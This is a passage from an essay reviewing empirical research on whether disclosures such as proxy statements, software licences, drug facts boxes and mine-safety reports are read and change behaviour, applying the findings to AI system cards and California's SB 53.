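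The timing suggests that people were preparing to vote. Views jumped once the proxy statement came out, usually 40 to 50 days before the meeting, and fell on weekends. About two weeks before Apple's 2015 meeting, for example, computers at Vanguard made eight such requests in one day, and they made five more a week later.

The five largest fund families opened the proxy statements of 29 per cent of the companies they owned. Rational ignorance would predict far less attention from a small shareholder, but these families hold large stakes and vote at nearly every meeting. They must have voted at the other 71 per cent without opening the document on EDGAR. They may have read it elsewhere, applied a standing policy or followed someone's recommendation.

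Attention also varied by company. Counting each company once a year, none of the 89 fund families looked at the proxy statement in 5 per cent of cases, only one did in 17 per cent, and more than ten did in 6 per cent. Funds read more when they held more of a company, when the company was large and when it had recently done badly. They read less about companies whose rules protected managers from shareholders, perhaps because voting there was less likely to change anything.

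Iliev and colleagues found that a fund did more research on a company when other funds were researching it too, even after they controlled for the characteristics of the fund, the company and the meeting. This is the opposite of what the simple volunteer's dilemma predicts, in which each person reads less when she expects others to read. They suggest that a fund rarely wins a vote alone, so reading is more worthwhile when others are likely to join in. A widely known controversy could produce the same pattern, and controls for company size or past performance wouldn't remove its effect.

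When a meeting had one especially controversial item, funds that did more research were also more likely to vote against the advice of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the most influential of the firms that sell voting recommendations. Their reading may have changed some votes, but funds that already intended to disagree with ISS could also have read more to find supporting evidence.

The published version, *Investors' Attention to Corporate Governance* (2021), also tests whether companies behave differently when investors pay attention. More than half of shareholder meetings take place in spring, when funds have too many votes to study each one closely. In the 2019 draft, funds did 7.4 per cent less research on companies that met then. If meeting dates are otherwise unrelated to how managers behave, this drop works as a natural experiment on the effect of investor attention. According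 to a summary from Drexel LeBow, the business school of one of the researchers, more research caused a 14.8 per cent fall in capital spending and 19.7 per cent fewer mergers and acquisitions. Companies also paid out more to shareholders.

This is rare evidence that disclosure can change the discloser's conduct. But analysts and reporters are also busy in spring, so some of the effect may come from their attention rather than the funds'. Lower investment benefits shareholders if managers were wasting money on acquisitions, but harms them if the projects were good.

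### Which small shareholders vote

Small investors leave clearer records of voting than of reading. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2021; published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2022) uses anonymous data from Broadridge, which handles most American proxy voting. The data cover 46 million accounts of retail shareholders (people who invest for themselves) at nearly 18,000 meetings from 2015 to 2017.

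On average, 11 per cent of a company's retail accounts voted at a meeting. Larger holders voted more often, so the accounts that voted held 32 per cent of retail shares. Shareholders overall voted about 79 per cent of shares, largely because institutions are under strong regulatory pressure to vote. Only 7 million of the 46 million retail accounts, about 15 per cent, voted at least once in the three years.

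The pattern broadly fits Downs's reasoning about elections, with one term added. In the standard formula, a person votes if

P × B − C + D > 0

P is a shareholder's chance of deciding the result, B is her gain from winning, C is the effort of voting, and the added term, D, is any satisfaction she gets from voting itself. Among accounts at the same meeting, turnout was 1.8 percentage points higher for stakes twice as large, a sizeable difference given average turnout of 8 to 9 per cent in that part of the study. Shareholders also voted more at companies that had performed badly. Retail shareholders voted 46 per cent of their shares on mergers and acquisitions, where more money is usually at stake.

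But 2.7 per cent of accounts voted even when they owned less than a billionth of the company, a stake of under $100 in a company worth $100 billion. Some shareholders also voted where one institution held more than half the shares, so their votes could not have changed the outcome. For these people, D must outweigh C. Shareholders from counties with high turnout in the 2016 presidential election also voted more in company elections, which suggests that some people are more inclined to vote in general.

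A vote does not prove that the voter read the proxy statement. Of the accounts that took part in annual meetings, 58 per cent backed management on every item, which they could do without opening it. The others opposed at least one item. Retail shareholders tended to punish managers for poor results, but they could see those results in the share price without reading the statement. If most non-voters also left it unread, 11 per cent may well be closer to an upper limit on careful reading than to an estimate of it.

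Even at this low turnout, small shareholders affected results. Brav and colleagues recalculated the results of votes on non-routine proposals, excluding director elections, without retail shareholders' votes. The outcome changed for 161 proposals, about as many as when they removed the votes of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers. Disclosure can therefore influence a company through small shareholders even when only a small fraction of them vote, provided there are enough voters in total and a formal process counts their votes.

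### When a short notice replaced the documents

From 2007, the SEC let companies post proxy materials online instead of mailing them to every shareholder. Under this "notice-and-access" system, according to Compliance Week, companies mail shareholders a notice with instructions for finding the materials online or requesting paper copies. The notice is short and prominent, so the change at first seems to test whether brevity helps.

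Retail voting fell under the e-proxy system. IR Impact's *E-proxy backlash* (2009) reported disappointing turnout among small shareholders of the 653 companies that adopted it in its first year. A large gap remained a decade later, when DFIN (2019), citing Broadridge, reported that 30.9 per cent of holders voted when they received the full set of documents and 5 per cent when they received a notice. This comparison is unreliable, and DFIN also had an interest in the result because it sells printing to companies.

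Companies choose how to deliver the documents, which makes it hard to tell whether full mailings raise turnout. Small shareholders tend to support managers, and *Managerial Reliance on the Retail Shareholder Vote* (2020) describes managers paying for full mailings to raise retail turnout. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Proxy Delivery Methods Show How Managers Rely on the Retail Shareholder Vote* (2017), which summarizes the same research, adds that managers use those votes to show strong support when the company is doing badly. Shareholders vote more at such companies anyway, so full mailings would coincide with high turnout even if they had no effect on it.

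Geoffroy (2018) used rule changes in the United States and Canada to get around some of this. Electronic distribution reduced total participation by about 1 to 2 per cent. If all the lost votes came from retail investors, their participation fell by roughly 7 to 17 per cent. The effect on results depended on whether brokers voted instead. American brokers could vote on some matters for customers who had sent no instructions, and they usually sided with management. A summary of the research, *Electronic Proxy Statement Dissemination and Shareholder Monitoring* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), reports that support for management rose where brokers gained these votes. It fell in the United States after reforms restricted broker voting, and in Canada, which has no broker voting.

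The Broadridge data allow a cleaner test. Some shareholders had told their broker that they wanted paper or email, and they kept getting it whatever the company did. The rest received the company's default. When a company switched from full mailings to notices, only the default group was affected, so Brav and colleagues could compare its turnout with that of other shareholders in the same company. They also compared each account with itself in other years and at other companies. Before the switch, turnout in the paper, email and default groups had moved in parallel. Afterwards, it fell from about 9 to 6 per cent in the default group and stayed the same in the others. When companies switched back to full mailings, the default group's turnout rose from about 6 to 10 per cent. Overall, they estimated that full mailings raised turnout by 3.2 percentage points.

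The switch therefore caused a fall in voting. According to the 2021 version of the paper, this happened because shareholders who received only the notice could no longer easily vote by post or telephone, as the SEC's rule did not allow companies to offer those methods with it. Among people in the default group who had voted by post or telephone the year before, turnout dropped by 45 percentage points after the switch, while turnout among those who had voted online did not change. This is a better explanation than the one in an earlier draft (Brav, Cain and Zytnick 2019), which described the result as the effect of sending a full package of information and so made it sound as though people vote more when they have more to read.

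This result makes it hard to use notice-and-access as evidence for or against short disclosures. The online voters received a single sheet instead of a thick package and voted just as often. They may have read the documents online, or they may never have read them on paper, and the voting records don't show which. The records do show that a small obstacle to voting, such as no longer receiving a reply envelope, can stop nearly half of a group that had voted the year before.

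### Changes that investors missed

The proxy studies provide little evidence on whether readers notice what matters in a document. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by the finance researchers Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, tested this with annual and quarterly reports. It measured how much the wording of each report differed from the company's equivalent report a year earlier. Companies often reuse most of the text, so a substantial change may signal a development such as a new lawsuit.

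Large changes to the reports tended to precede bad news and lower profits, but share prices hardly reacted when the reports came out. Prices fell over the following months, as investors gradually learned of the problems. An investor who bought shares in companies with few changes, and bet against those with many, could have earned up to 1.88 per cent a month more than standard models of risk would predict.

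This is surprising because the readers had money at stake and the older report was freely available. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that some information must stay out of prices, or nobody would earn anything by looking for it. But comparing two public documents takes little effort, so by their argument the reward for doing it should be smaller. The result of 1.88 per cent is the best of several versions of the strategy, and trading costs would reduce it. Even so, investors seem to have missed warnings that software could have flagged in seconds. They probably read each report on its own without checking what had changed since the last one.

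### Paying someone else to read

Proxy advisers are the market's main solution to free riding on votes. A fund that owns shares in 3,000 companies would need a large staff to study every proxy statement, but ISS or its main rival, Glass Lewis, can study each one once and sell its recommendation to hundreds of funds. Regulation creates part of the demand. Copland, Larcker and Tayan (2018) explain in *Proxy Advisory Firms* that the SEC requires institutional investors to vote but lets them meet this duty by relying on an adviser's guidelines.

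Votes follow ISS's advice closely. In the Broadridge study, shareholder proposals won 36 per cent of all votes when ISS supported them and 8 per cent when it opposed them. This could mean that ISS supports good proposals, which investors would have backed anyway. Retail shareholders offer a rough check, because most of them probably never see the recommendations. Their support was 17 per cent for proposals that ISS favoured and 14 per cent for the others, so the proposals ISS favoured were not much more attractive to shareholders in general. But institutions' preferences may have differed from those of small investors, and ISS may have designed its advice to suit the institutions.

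Estimates of how many votes ISS moves by itself vary widely. In *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (2010), Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan controlled for other facts about the candidates in board elections and estimated that ISS moves 6 to 10 per cent of votes. Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen found a much larger effect in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016). They studied votes on executive pay at companies just above and just below a performance cutoff that ISS used to decide which companies to examine more closely. The two groups were nearly alike, but companies below the cutoff were more likely to get a negative recommendation, which reduced support by about 25 percentage points. The second method better accounts for the possibility that ISS and investors are reacting to the same facts, but its result applies only to companies near the cutoff and to votes on pay.

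If advice moves votes this much, some funds are probably using it instead of reading proxy statements. *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (Iliev and Lowry, 2015) found that over a quarter of mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS. This is efficient if the advice is good, but hundreds of funds may repeat any mistake ISS makes. Copland and colleagues complain that advisers do not reveal enough about their methods for outsiders to judge.

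American regulators have tried several times to control proxy advisers. In 2020, the SEC adopted rules that treated their recommendations as solicitation, subject to the proxy rules. It withdrew some of the requirements in 2022, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court held that the SEC had no power to treat such advice as solicitation. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring advisers to warn clients when a recommendation rested on non-financial considerations, but a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it against ISS and Glass Lewis. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on advisers again. These disputes suggest that companies and politicians believe the recommendations matter.

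### How far this applies to AI

Shareholders have more reason to read a proxy statement than most people have to read a system card. They own part of the company, receive the statement or a notice of it before a set date, and can vote on the proposals in it. Yet about nine in ten retail accounts do not vote. Most people affected by an AI model have no stake in the developer and no vote on its safeguards, so it would be surprising if a larger share of them read its system card closely. The number of readers could still be large, because a popular model has far more users than any company has shareholders, and more people enjoy reading about AI than about executive pay.

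Large business customers are the nearest equivalent to the fund families, and contract renewals give them a deadline for deciding. But funds pay advisers because they must vote at thousands of meetings, and hospitals and banks have no comparable duty to judge how well their AI suppliers handle catastrophic risk. A government could create such a duty, for example by requiring public agencies to record a safety assessment before they buy a model. Agencies would then have a reason to pay for expert ratings, though experience with ISS suggests that many would adopt the rating without opening the model's card.

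The 45-point fall among postal and telephone voters also matters for AI, because readers of system cards have fewer ways to act than those voters still had. Readers can use the contact details in a Californian transparency report, but the developer does not have to count or answer their messages. They can also complain or switch to another product, but neither is as easy as ticking a box on a proxy card they already have.

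*Lazy Prices* suggests an efficient way to read frontier AI frameworks. Because SB 53 requires large developers to publish every material change, a watchdog could use software to compare each version with the last and read closely only what had changed. This would work less well for system cards, because each one describes a different model and much of the text would change even if the developer's standards did not.

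Readership of AI disclosures would also be easier to measure if California kept copies in a state database and published logs showing how often people opened them there, as the SEC does for proxy statements.

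## Tests of shorter and more prominent notices

When American companies replaced thick proxy packages with a short notice, many shareholders also lost an easy way to vote, so the effect of the shorter document could not be isolated from the voting records. Researchers have avoided this problem by running experiments that change only the notice, using drug advertisements, fund prospectuses, privacy policies, ballot guides and, more recently, documents about AI. Most of these experiments start with the notice already in front of the reader, so they don't test whether people would open it. The best evidence on that comes from records of what people clicked on while shopping for software.

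### Opening the document

A software licence is a long contract that sets out what the buyer may do with a program and limits what the seller owes if it fails. Like a system card, it is usually public and a click or two away when somebody is choosing a product. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part of it. In a 2009 draft covering fewer companies, Bakos and colleagues reported that people who opened a retailer's licence typically spent 29 seconds on it. The average licence had about 2,300 words, which would take eight to ten minutes to read.

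People describe their own habits very differently. The draft cites a survey of 147 students in which 60 per cent claimed to skim or read parts of a standard contract before agreeing to it.

Making the licence more prominent hardly made shoppers more likely to open it. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model legal rules, had recommended that online sellers make buyers click "I agree" next to the licence and make the terms too conspicuous to miss. California's requirement that AI developers publish "clearly and conspicuously" is similar. Marotta-Wurgler (2011) tested the recommendation in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, using browsing records from January 2007. She compared 22 companies that put an "I agree" button near a link to the licence with 56 that only posted the licence somewhere on their sites. The table gives the share of visits in which the shopper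 opened the licence, first counting each browsing session separately and then combining each person's visits to a company over the month.

| Who counts as a shopper | Sessions: posted on site | Sessions: "I agree" | Month: posted on site | Month: "I agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed at least 2 pages | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| Viewed at least 5 pages | 0.05% | 0.16% | 0.09% | 0.23% |
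| Began to check out | 0.09% | 0.52% | 0.14% | 1.46% |

Shoppers opened the licence between two and ten times as often when they had to agree to it, but almost nobody opened it either way. Marotta-Wurgler calculated an average gain of 0.36 percentage points across the six comparisons, or one extra reader for every 278 shoppers. This is probably too high. More than half of the average comes from the figure of 1.46 per cent, which represents three readers among 205 buyers. When she controlled for differences between companies, products and shoppers, the effect became slightly negative under the two broader definitions and statistically insignificant for people who had begun to check out.

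The companies chose their own designs, so this was not a randomised experiment. But an unmeasured difference between the companies would have to be very large to hide a useful increase in readership. Three other companies printed the whole licence on the checkout page, where no buyer could avoid seeing it. Visitors typically spent about 65 seconds on that page, including the time needed to enter their name, billing address and card details.

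A conspicuous link is therefore unlikely to bring many ordinary customers to a system card. Readership would have to rise a hundredfold to reach even 10–20% of customers, although some will find a card more interesting than a licence, and the records are nearly 20 years old. The Institute's drafters also hoped that posting licences would help watchdog groups find bad terms. Household shopping records can't show whether it does, but helping such groups may be the better argument for a conspicuous link in the case of AI.

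The records also bear on Schwartz and Wilde's hope that a few careful buyers will protect the rest. Bakos and colleagues estimated how many readers that would take. They put the cost to a seller of offering favourable terms at about 20 per cent of the product's price, using the price of a year's maintenance and support as a rough guide. Suppose 1,000 people want a $50 program that costs almost nothing to copy. Better terms would cost the seller $10 per sale, or $10,000 in all, while each reader who walks away from the worse terms costs it $50. Better terms would therefore pay for themselves only if the seller would otherwise lose 200 readers, and only one or two of the 1,000 read the terms. Even if the maintenance price overstates the cost tenfold, the seller would still have to lose 20.

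Buyers did not learn about licences from intermediaries either. Bakos and colleagues checked visits to 25 popular websites that might carry information about licence terms, including consumer magazines and technology news. In 148,552 browsing sessions, three shoppers reached a page with such information. If AI customers behave similarly, few will see the ratings of developers that a watchdog posts on its own site unless the press reports them or a seller displays them.

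In an earlier study of 515 software retailers, Marotta-Wurgler found that companies that showed their terms only after payment did not have more one-sided terms than companies that showed them beforehand. Concern for reputation may restrain both groups, or companies that show their terms beforehand may not expect anyone to read them.

### Understanding what it says

Short standard forms do better once people have received them. The best-known example is the drug facts box, a one-page table designed by Dartmouth physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin. It lists the chance of each main benefit and side effect for people who took a medicine and people who did not.

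The two physicians started from a problem much like that of the system card. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its reviews of the evidence for new drugs, but *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) says critically that these reviews are often hundreds of pages long and poorly summarised. Patients mostly see advertisements instead. One for Abilify, a drug that people with depression can add to an antidepressant, gave no figures for how well it worked. The box for Abilify shows that patients who took it improved by only three points more on a 60-point scale than patients who took a placebo, and that many more of them developed severe restlessness. The advertisement had listed this side effect among milder complaints such as headache.

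In 2009, Schwartz, Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of the box. The first concerned two heartburn drugs, one clearly better than the other. According to Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, an article in Dartmouth's medical magazine, 109 people saw the drugs' advertisements with boxes and 122 saw them with the usual small print. Of those who saw the boxes, 70 per cent correctly said that the better drug was "a lot more effective", compared with 8 per cent of the others. According to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, the second trial had 219 participants and concerned drugs that prevent heart attacks. With the box, 72 per cent correctly identified how much a statin reduced the risk, compared with 9 per cent without it. Of those without it, 65 per cent overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

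These differences are very large, but the ordinary advertisements did not contain the figures, so their readers could only guess. The trials show that people can use numbers when given them, but are weaker evidence on whether a table works better than a paragraph.

Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, tested the effect of format alone. They gave 2,305 British adults information about either antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccines. Half read it as a table and half read the same content as prose. The table improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations, so a typical table reader would outscore about 65 per cent of prose readers. The benefit was similar at every level of education and skill with numbers. Six weeks later, the table group remembered only slightly more (0.12 standard deviations).

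Where an AI developer has already published the figures, the second result is the better guide, so moving them from page 90 into a table would help readers moderately. If the form required a developer to supply a figure that its card would otherwise omit, the gains might be closer to those in the 2009 trials.

### Choosing differently

People who understand a notice do not always act on it, but in the heartburn trial 68 per cent of the group with boxes chose the better drug, compared with 31 per cent of the others. Schwartz and Woloshin later tested much smaller additions in a national trial with 2,944 participants. When they briefly explained that a drug may lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks, the share who chose a drug proven to prevent them rose from 59 to 71 per cent. A similar explanation about the uncertain safety of new drugs raised the share who chose an equally effective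 older one from 34 to 53 per cent. The two physicians founded a company, Informulary, and declared their shares in it as a conflict of interest, so more trials by people with no financial interest in the box would be useful.

Brick and colleagues found that the table did not change treatment decisions on average. They had deliberately chosen treatments with no clearly right answer, so this result does not mean the table failed. People who understand the evidence on flu vaccines can still disagree about whether a small benefit is worth having.

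The SEC lets mutual funds send customers a summary prospectus of a few pages instead of the full legal document. *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (2009), by John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian, compared the two in an experiment with 186 Harvard staff, who built portfolios of share and bond funds from either the full or the summary documents. The summary saved participants some effort but had no detectable effect on what they chose. Participants did not avoid funds with high sales charges even when the investment would last only a month, too short a time for better performance to make up the cost. To justify such choices, they would have had to expect an annual return about 24 percentage points higher than that of the portfolio with the lowest charges.

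In an online experiment, Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016) asked people to share sensitive details about their sexual behaviour. Some saw a conventional privacy policy, and others saw versions simplified on experts' advice, including a short box styled as a warning label. The simpler versions had little or no effect on what people understood, what they expected the company to do with the data, or how much they revealed. Participants in the drug trials had been asked to compare two products, and the box they were given helped them do so. In the privacy experiment, participants had to get past the notice to reach their task, which may be why they paid it so little attention.

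Even people who seek out a document may not act on it. A companion article, *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012), found that the few shoppers who opened a software licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the terms were.

The closest test of informed participation in public decisions comes from Oregon, where citizens vote directly on proposed laws. Under the state's Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen randomly selected voters spend several days questioning campaigners and experts about a proposal. They then write a one-page statement of the most important facts and arguments, which the state prints in the official pamphlet it mails to voters before the election.

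In 2010, one panel examined Measure 73, which proposed longer minimum sentences for certain repeat offenders, and 21 of its 24 members opposed it. John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues tested the panel's statement in an online experiment (*Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*, 2018). Roughly two thirds of the people who had not seen the statement supported the measure, compared with around 40 per cent of those who read it. Readers may simply have followed the panel's vote, which the statement reported, but they also seem to have learned something. Kristinn Már and John Gastil found that reading such statements made voters' factual beliefs more accurate, even when the facts did not suit their politics (*Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning*, 2020).

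Measure 73 passed anyway, with about 57 per cent of the vote. The panel was new and many voters had not heard of it. In later elections about half of Oregon's voters knew of the review, far more than the share of shoppers who open a licence. This may be because the state mailed voters the statement in a pamphlet that many already used.

### Being handed a notice and finding one

The difference between the experiment and the election on Measure 73 illustrates a limit of nearly all these trials. The experimenter shows participants the notice on a screen or mails it to them, often pays them to take part, and then asks them questions about it. Because the experiment requires everyone to open the document, the results measure only what happens after people open it, not how many would have opened it on their own.

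A notice that greatly helps its readers can still have little effect overall if few people open it. Suppose a one-page summary of AI safety results worked as well as the drug box, raising the share of readers who choose the better product from 31 to 68 per cent. If 2 in 1,000 customers open it, then 200 out of 100,000 will read it, and 74 will choose better because of it. If the seller instead shows it to everyone on the payment page and half of them read it, 18,500 will choose better. In this example, moving the summary helps far more than rewording it could, because only 200 customers open it in its original place.

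Those figures depend on the assumption that people who open a summary by choice respond like people in a trial, which may be false. Someone who seeks out safety information probably cares about it more than the average participant, but may also know most of it already. The average customer on the payment page is in a hurry and has other things to read. A realistic test would show the summary to a random half of the visitors to a developer's sales page, then record how many looked at it and what they bought.

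### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that legislators should stop relying on disclosure laws rather than try to improve the notices. They reviewed such laws, on subjects from mortgages to medical consent, in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014).

They argue that most people dislike making complicated decisions and would rather have advice than data, and that many read poorly or struggle with numbers. A disclosure short enough for these people therefore leaves out things that matter. Simpler language cannot solve this, because a mortgage is complicated however plainly the lender describes it.

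Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that each disclosure competes with all the others, which they call the accumulation problem. A legislator considers one notice at a time and reasonably thinks that people can spare ten minutes to read it. But at that rate, someone who accepts 100 software licences and privacy policies a year would need about 17 hours to read them, not counting disclosures from her bank or doctor. Shortening one notice helps only a little if the other 99 stay the same.

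They also explain why legislatures keep passing disclosure laws. Disclosure costs the government almost nothing, offends few voters and lets legislators respond to a scandal without banning anything. When it fails, the usual remedy is more disclosure. Disclosure can do harm by taking the place of something better. Marotta-Wurgler similarly warns that judges may police unfair contract terms less strictly if they believe that prominent disclosure has made the market work. A legislature could also put off requiring particular safeguards from AI developers because it assumes that published reports already keep them careful.

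The click records and the experiments on prospectuses and privacy notices support much of this argument. The drug trials and Oregon's statement are hard to reconcile with its strongest version, that ordinary people cannot or will not use technical information. Both deal with complicated subjects, and both changed a large share of their readers' decisions.

The notices that changed choices all gave readers something they had lacked. The drug boxes added figures that the advertisements left out, alongside the figures for people who had not taken the drug. The later explanations told people what a cholesterol result does not prove. Oregon's statement gave the verdict of fellow citizens who had studied the question. By contrast, the summary prospectus and the simplified privacy notices mostly restated what was already in the longer documents, as did Brick and colleagues' table, which improved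 understanding but did not change decisions. The new content may explain why some notices changed choices, but this is only a reasonable guess, because the studies are few and differ in other ways. It does fit Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that people prefer advice to data.

The successful notices also addressed a choice the reader already had to make, such as which of two drugs to take or whether to say yes or no, and they came from people who were not selling the product. The FDA's reviewers had checked the data in the boxes, and Schwartz and Woloshin wrote a handbook so that different authors would pick the same outcomes. Under the American state laws, by contrast, an AI developer summarises its own tests and decides which of them matter.

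A possible answer to the accumulation problem is to highlight less. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes a warning box with a standard government border, in which sellers would have to list only the terms that are worse than consumers expect, in order of importance to consumers. Surveys would establish what consumers expect. Applied to a system card, such a box would omit the many tests that a model passed as expected and begin with the result most likely to change a customer's mind. The box would be much shorter than a summary of the whole card, but developers would have a strong incentive to argue that customers already expected a bad result.

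### Tests with AI documents

Researchers have only begun to run comparable tests on AI documents, and none of the tests below used a frontier developer's full system card. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Anamaria Crisan and colleagues interviewed 30 people while they used different versions of a language model's card. Ten were experts in AI or its ethics, and 20 were analysts who used such models without formal training. The interactive version let readers try the model on their own examples and explore how it performed on different kinds of text. The interviews suggest that this helped the analysts understand and question the model, but they needed guidance on what to look for. The researchers aimed to improve the card's design, so they did not measure how much better people understood the interactive version or whether it led them to choose a different model.

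A later experiment is closer to the drug trials. Edyta Bogucka and colleagues, in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), gave 235 people either a full report on the risks and benefits of a proposed AI system or a compact card. The participants included AI developers, compliance specialists and members of the American public. Each wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This is encouraging for advocates of a short standard summary, because participants had to use the information in an argument, as journalists and campaigners do. But the researchers handed them the document, and the emails had no consequences.

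In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) asked 31 academics to describe how they had used AI in their research, with and without a structured form. With the form, their statements met more of the criteria for completeness and were 127 characters longer on average. The researchers did not test whether the extra detail helped readers. The result suggests that fixed questions make people report things they would otherwise leave out, though a company with an embarrassing test result has more reason to withhold information than these academics did.

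More detail can also make readers trust the discloser less. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) discusses an experiment in which 34 people read news articles with different labels about the use of AI. A one-line label did not reduce their trust compared with no label, but a detailed statement about human oversight and error reporting did. Prajod treats this as a failure because the journalists had hoped to build trust. For a safety report, lower trust may be the right result, because a reader who learns of a real weakness ought to trust the product less. However, a developer that sees trust fall could still decide to disclose less.

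Several readers in that experiment suggested a brief label with a button that opens the details. This layout would also be sensible for a system card, but the label itself would have to contain the most important finding. The licences in Marotta-Wurgler's study had a similar layout, with a link to the full text beside the "I agree" button, and hardly anybody clicked the link.

The only large test of AI documentation outside the laboratory took place on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for download. Weixin Liang and colleagues, in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), found that developers often left the limitations and evaluation sections of their model cards empty. They then added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Adding a card was associated with a moderate increase in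 weekly downloads.

This result gives developers a commercial reason to write better cards, and the setting is realistic, since the card appears on the page where people decide whether to download. But the result does not show that anybody weighed the risks. A detailed card usually explains how to run the model, which would attract users even if they skipped the section on limitations. It also gives search engines more text to find. Many downloads come from automated programs that don't read the card. The sample of forty-two models is also small, and any model's popularity can change quickly when a rival appears.

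Higher downloads are also an odd measure of success for a safety disclosure. If readers take warnings seriously, an honest card should reduce the use of some models, at least for tasks they do badly. In a more informative experiment, researchers would take models with serious weaknesses, add an accurate description of the weakness to the cards of a random half, and measure whether users moved to safer alternatives.

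## Safety records before and after they were publicised

Experiments on notices measure only what readers do. To find out whether publicity changes firms, researchers have compared injuries, violations or illnesses before and after a government made safety records more visible.

### Mine safety in financial reports

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Senator Jay Rockefeller responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, that year's financial reform law. The section requires mine owners that file with the SEC to list serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a notice within four business days of an "imminent danger order", which inspectors issue when a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone before the operator can remove it.

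Rockefeller said that companies had no duty to disclose their safety records publicly. But the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had posted its inspectors' citations on its website since 2000, usually within a day of the inspection. Disclosures under the new law mostly repeated this information a little later. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) used this overlap to measure the effect of putting already public information in a more prominent place.

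An earlier version of the study, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), compared 2,726 mines whose owners file with the SEC to 23,533 whose owners do not, from 2002 to 2013. The researchers measured how much each group's safety record changed after the law and subtracted one change from the other. If better equipment had made all mines safer in those years, the subtraction would have removed that effect.

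Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 per cent at the SEC companies' mines relative to the others. Injuries that killed a worker, permanently disabled one or kept one off work for at least a week fell by 13 per cent. These mines averaged 1.45 such injuries for every 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 full-time miners. A mine with 100 full-time miners would therefore have about one fewer such injury every five years.

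As safety improved, coal output per hour of labour fell by 7.1 per cent at mines that had to report, relative to the others. Labour costs equal about an eighth of a coal mine's revenue, so this added costs of about 0.9 per cent of revenue. *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where most of the researchers worked, gives 0.9 per cent as the fall in productivity itself, which makes the trade-off look much smaller than it was.

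Minor citations also fell, which suggests that inspectors were not simply going easier on companies that now had to report their citations. Lenient inspectors would probably have downgraded some serious violations to minor ones, which companies did not have to disclose, and minor citations would have risen. To check whether the disaster itself had frightened listed companies more than private ones, Christensen and colleagues looked at the 2006 Sago mine disaster, which caused a similar burst of news coverage and led to a law that covered all mines. Listed and private companies responded alike that time, which makes it more likely that the reporting rule caused the difference after 2010.

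The study comes close to isolating the effect of prominence, but the financial reports differed from the website in other ways too. MSHA's site showed the Jim Bridger mine in Wyoming as run by the Bridger Coal Company. PacifiCorp owned part of that company, MidAmerican Energy owned PacifiCorp, and Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, owned MidAmerican. Berkshire's annual report listed the citations for all its mines in one table under its own name. Senior managers also had to certify the reports every quarter. The fall in injuries may therefore have resulted as much from connecting the records with a well-known owner, or from making executives look at them, as from more people seeing them.

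### Who reacted to the mine reports

Investors reacted, though not strongly, to notices of imminent danger orders. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41 per cent in the two days after a company filed one, a result that is only weakly significant. Among companies that filed more than once, prices fell by about 2 per cent after the first notice and about 0.55 per cent after later ones, as one would expect if investors learned something new from the first.

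Before the law, when imminent danger orders appeared only on MSHA's website, share prices did not measurably move in the five trading days after an order. Once companies also had to file a notice, prices fell by an average of 0.7 per cent in those five days. Investors could have read about the orders on the website in both periods, and professional investors had good reason to, but apparently few did. Mutual funds also sold more shares when a company filed a notice than when the order appeared only on the website. Funds that advertise themselves as socially responsible sold the most, but the study found only 46 of them, and together they owned about 0.3 per cent of the average company.

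Three quarters of the 151 companies never had to file such a notice. If share prices drove the whole improvement, many companies must have acted out of fear of a fall they had not suffered. Managers may also have disliked seeing their record beside a competitor's. Christensen and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each motive contributed, and that the result may not apply to private firms.

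The effect is large given how few people read annual reports on EDGAR, especially since the mine tables are at the back of long reports. A few analysts and fund managers may be enough to produce it if they control a lot of money. That should encourage supporters of AI disclosure, but SB 53 requires developers to publish on their own websites, which is more like posting records in the MSHA database than including them in a financial filing.

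### Press releases about the worst workplaces

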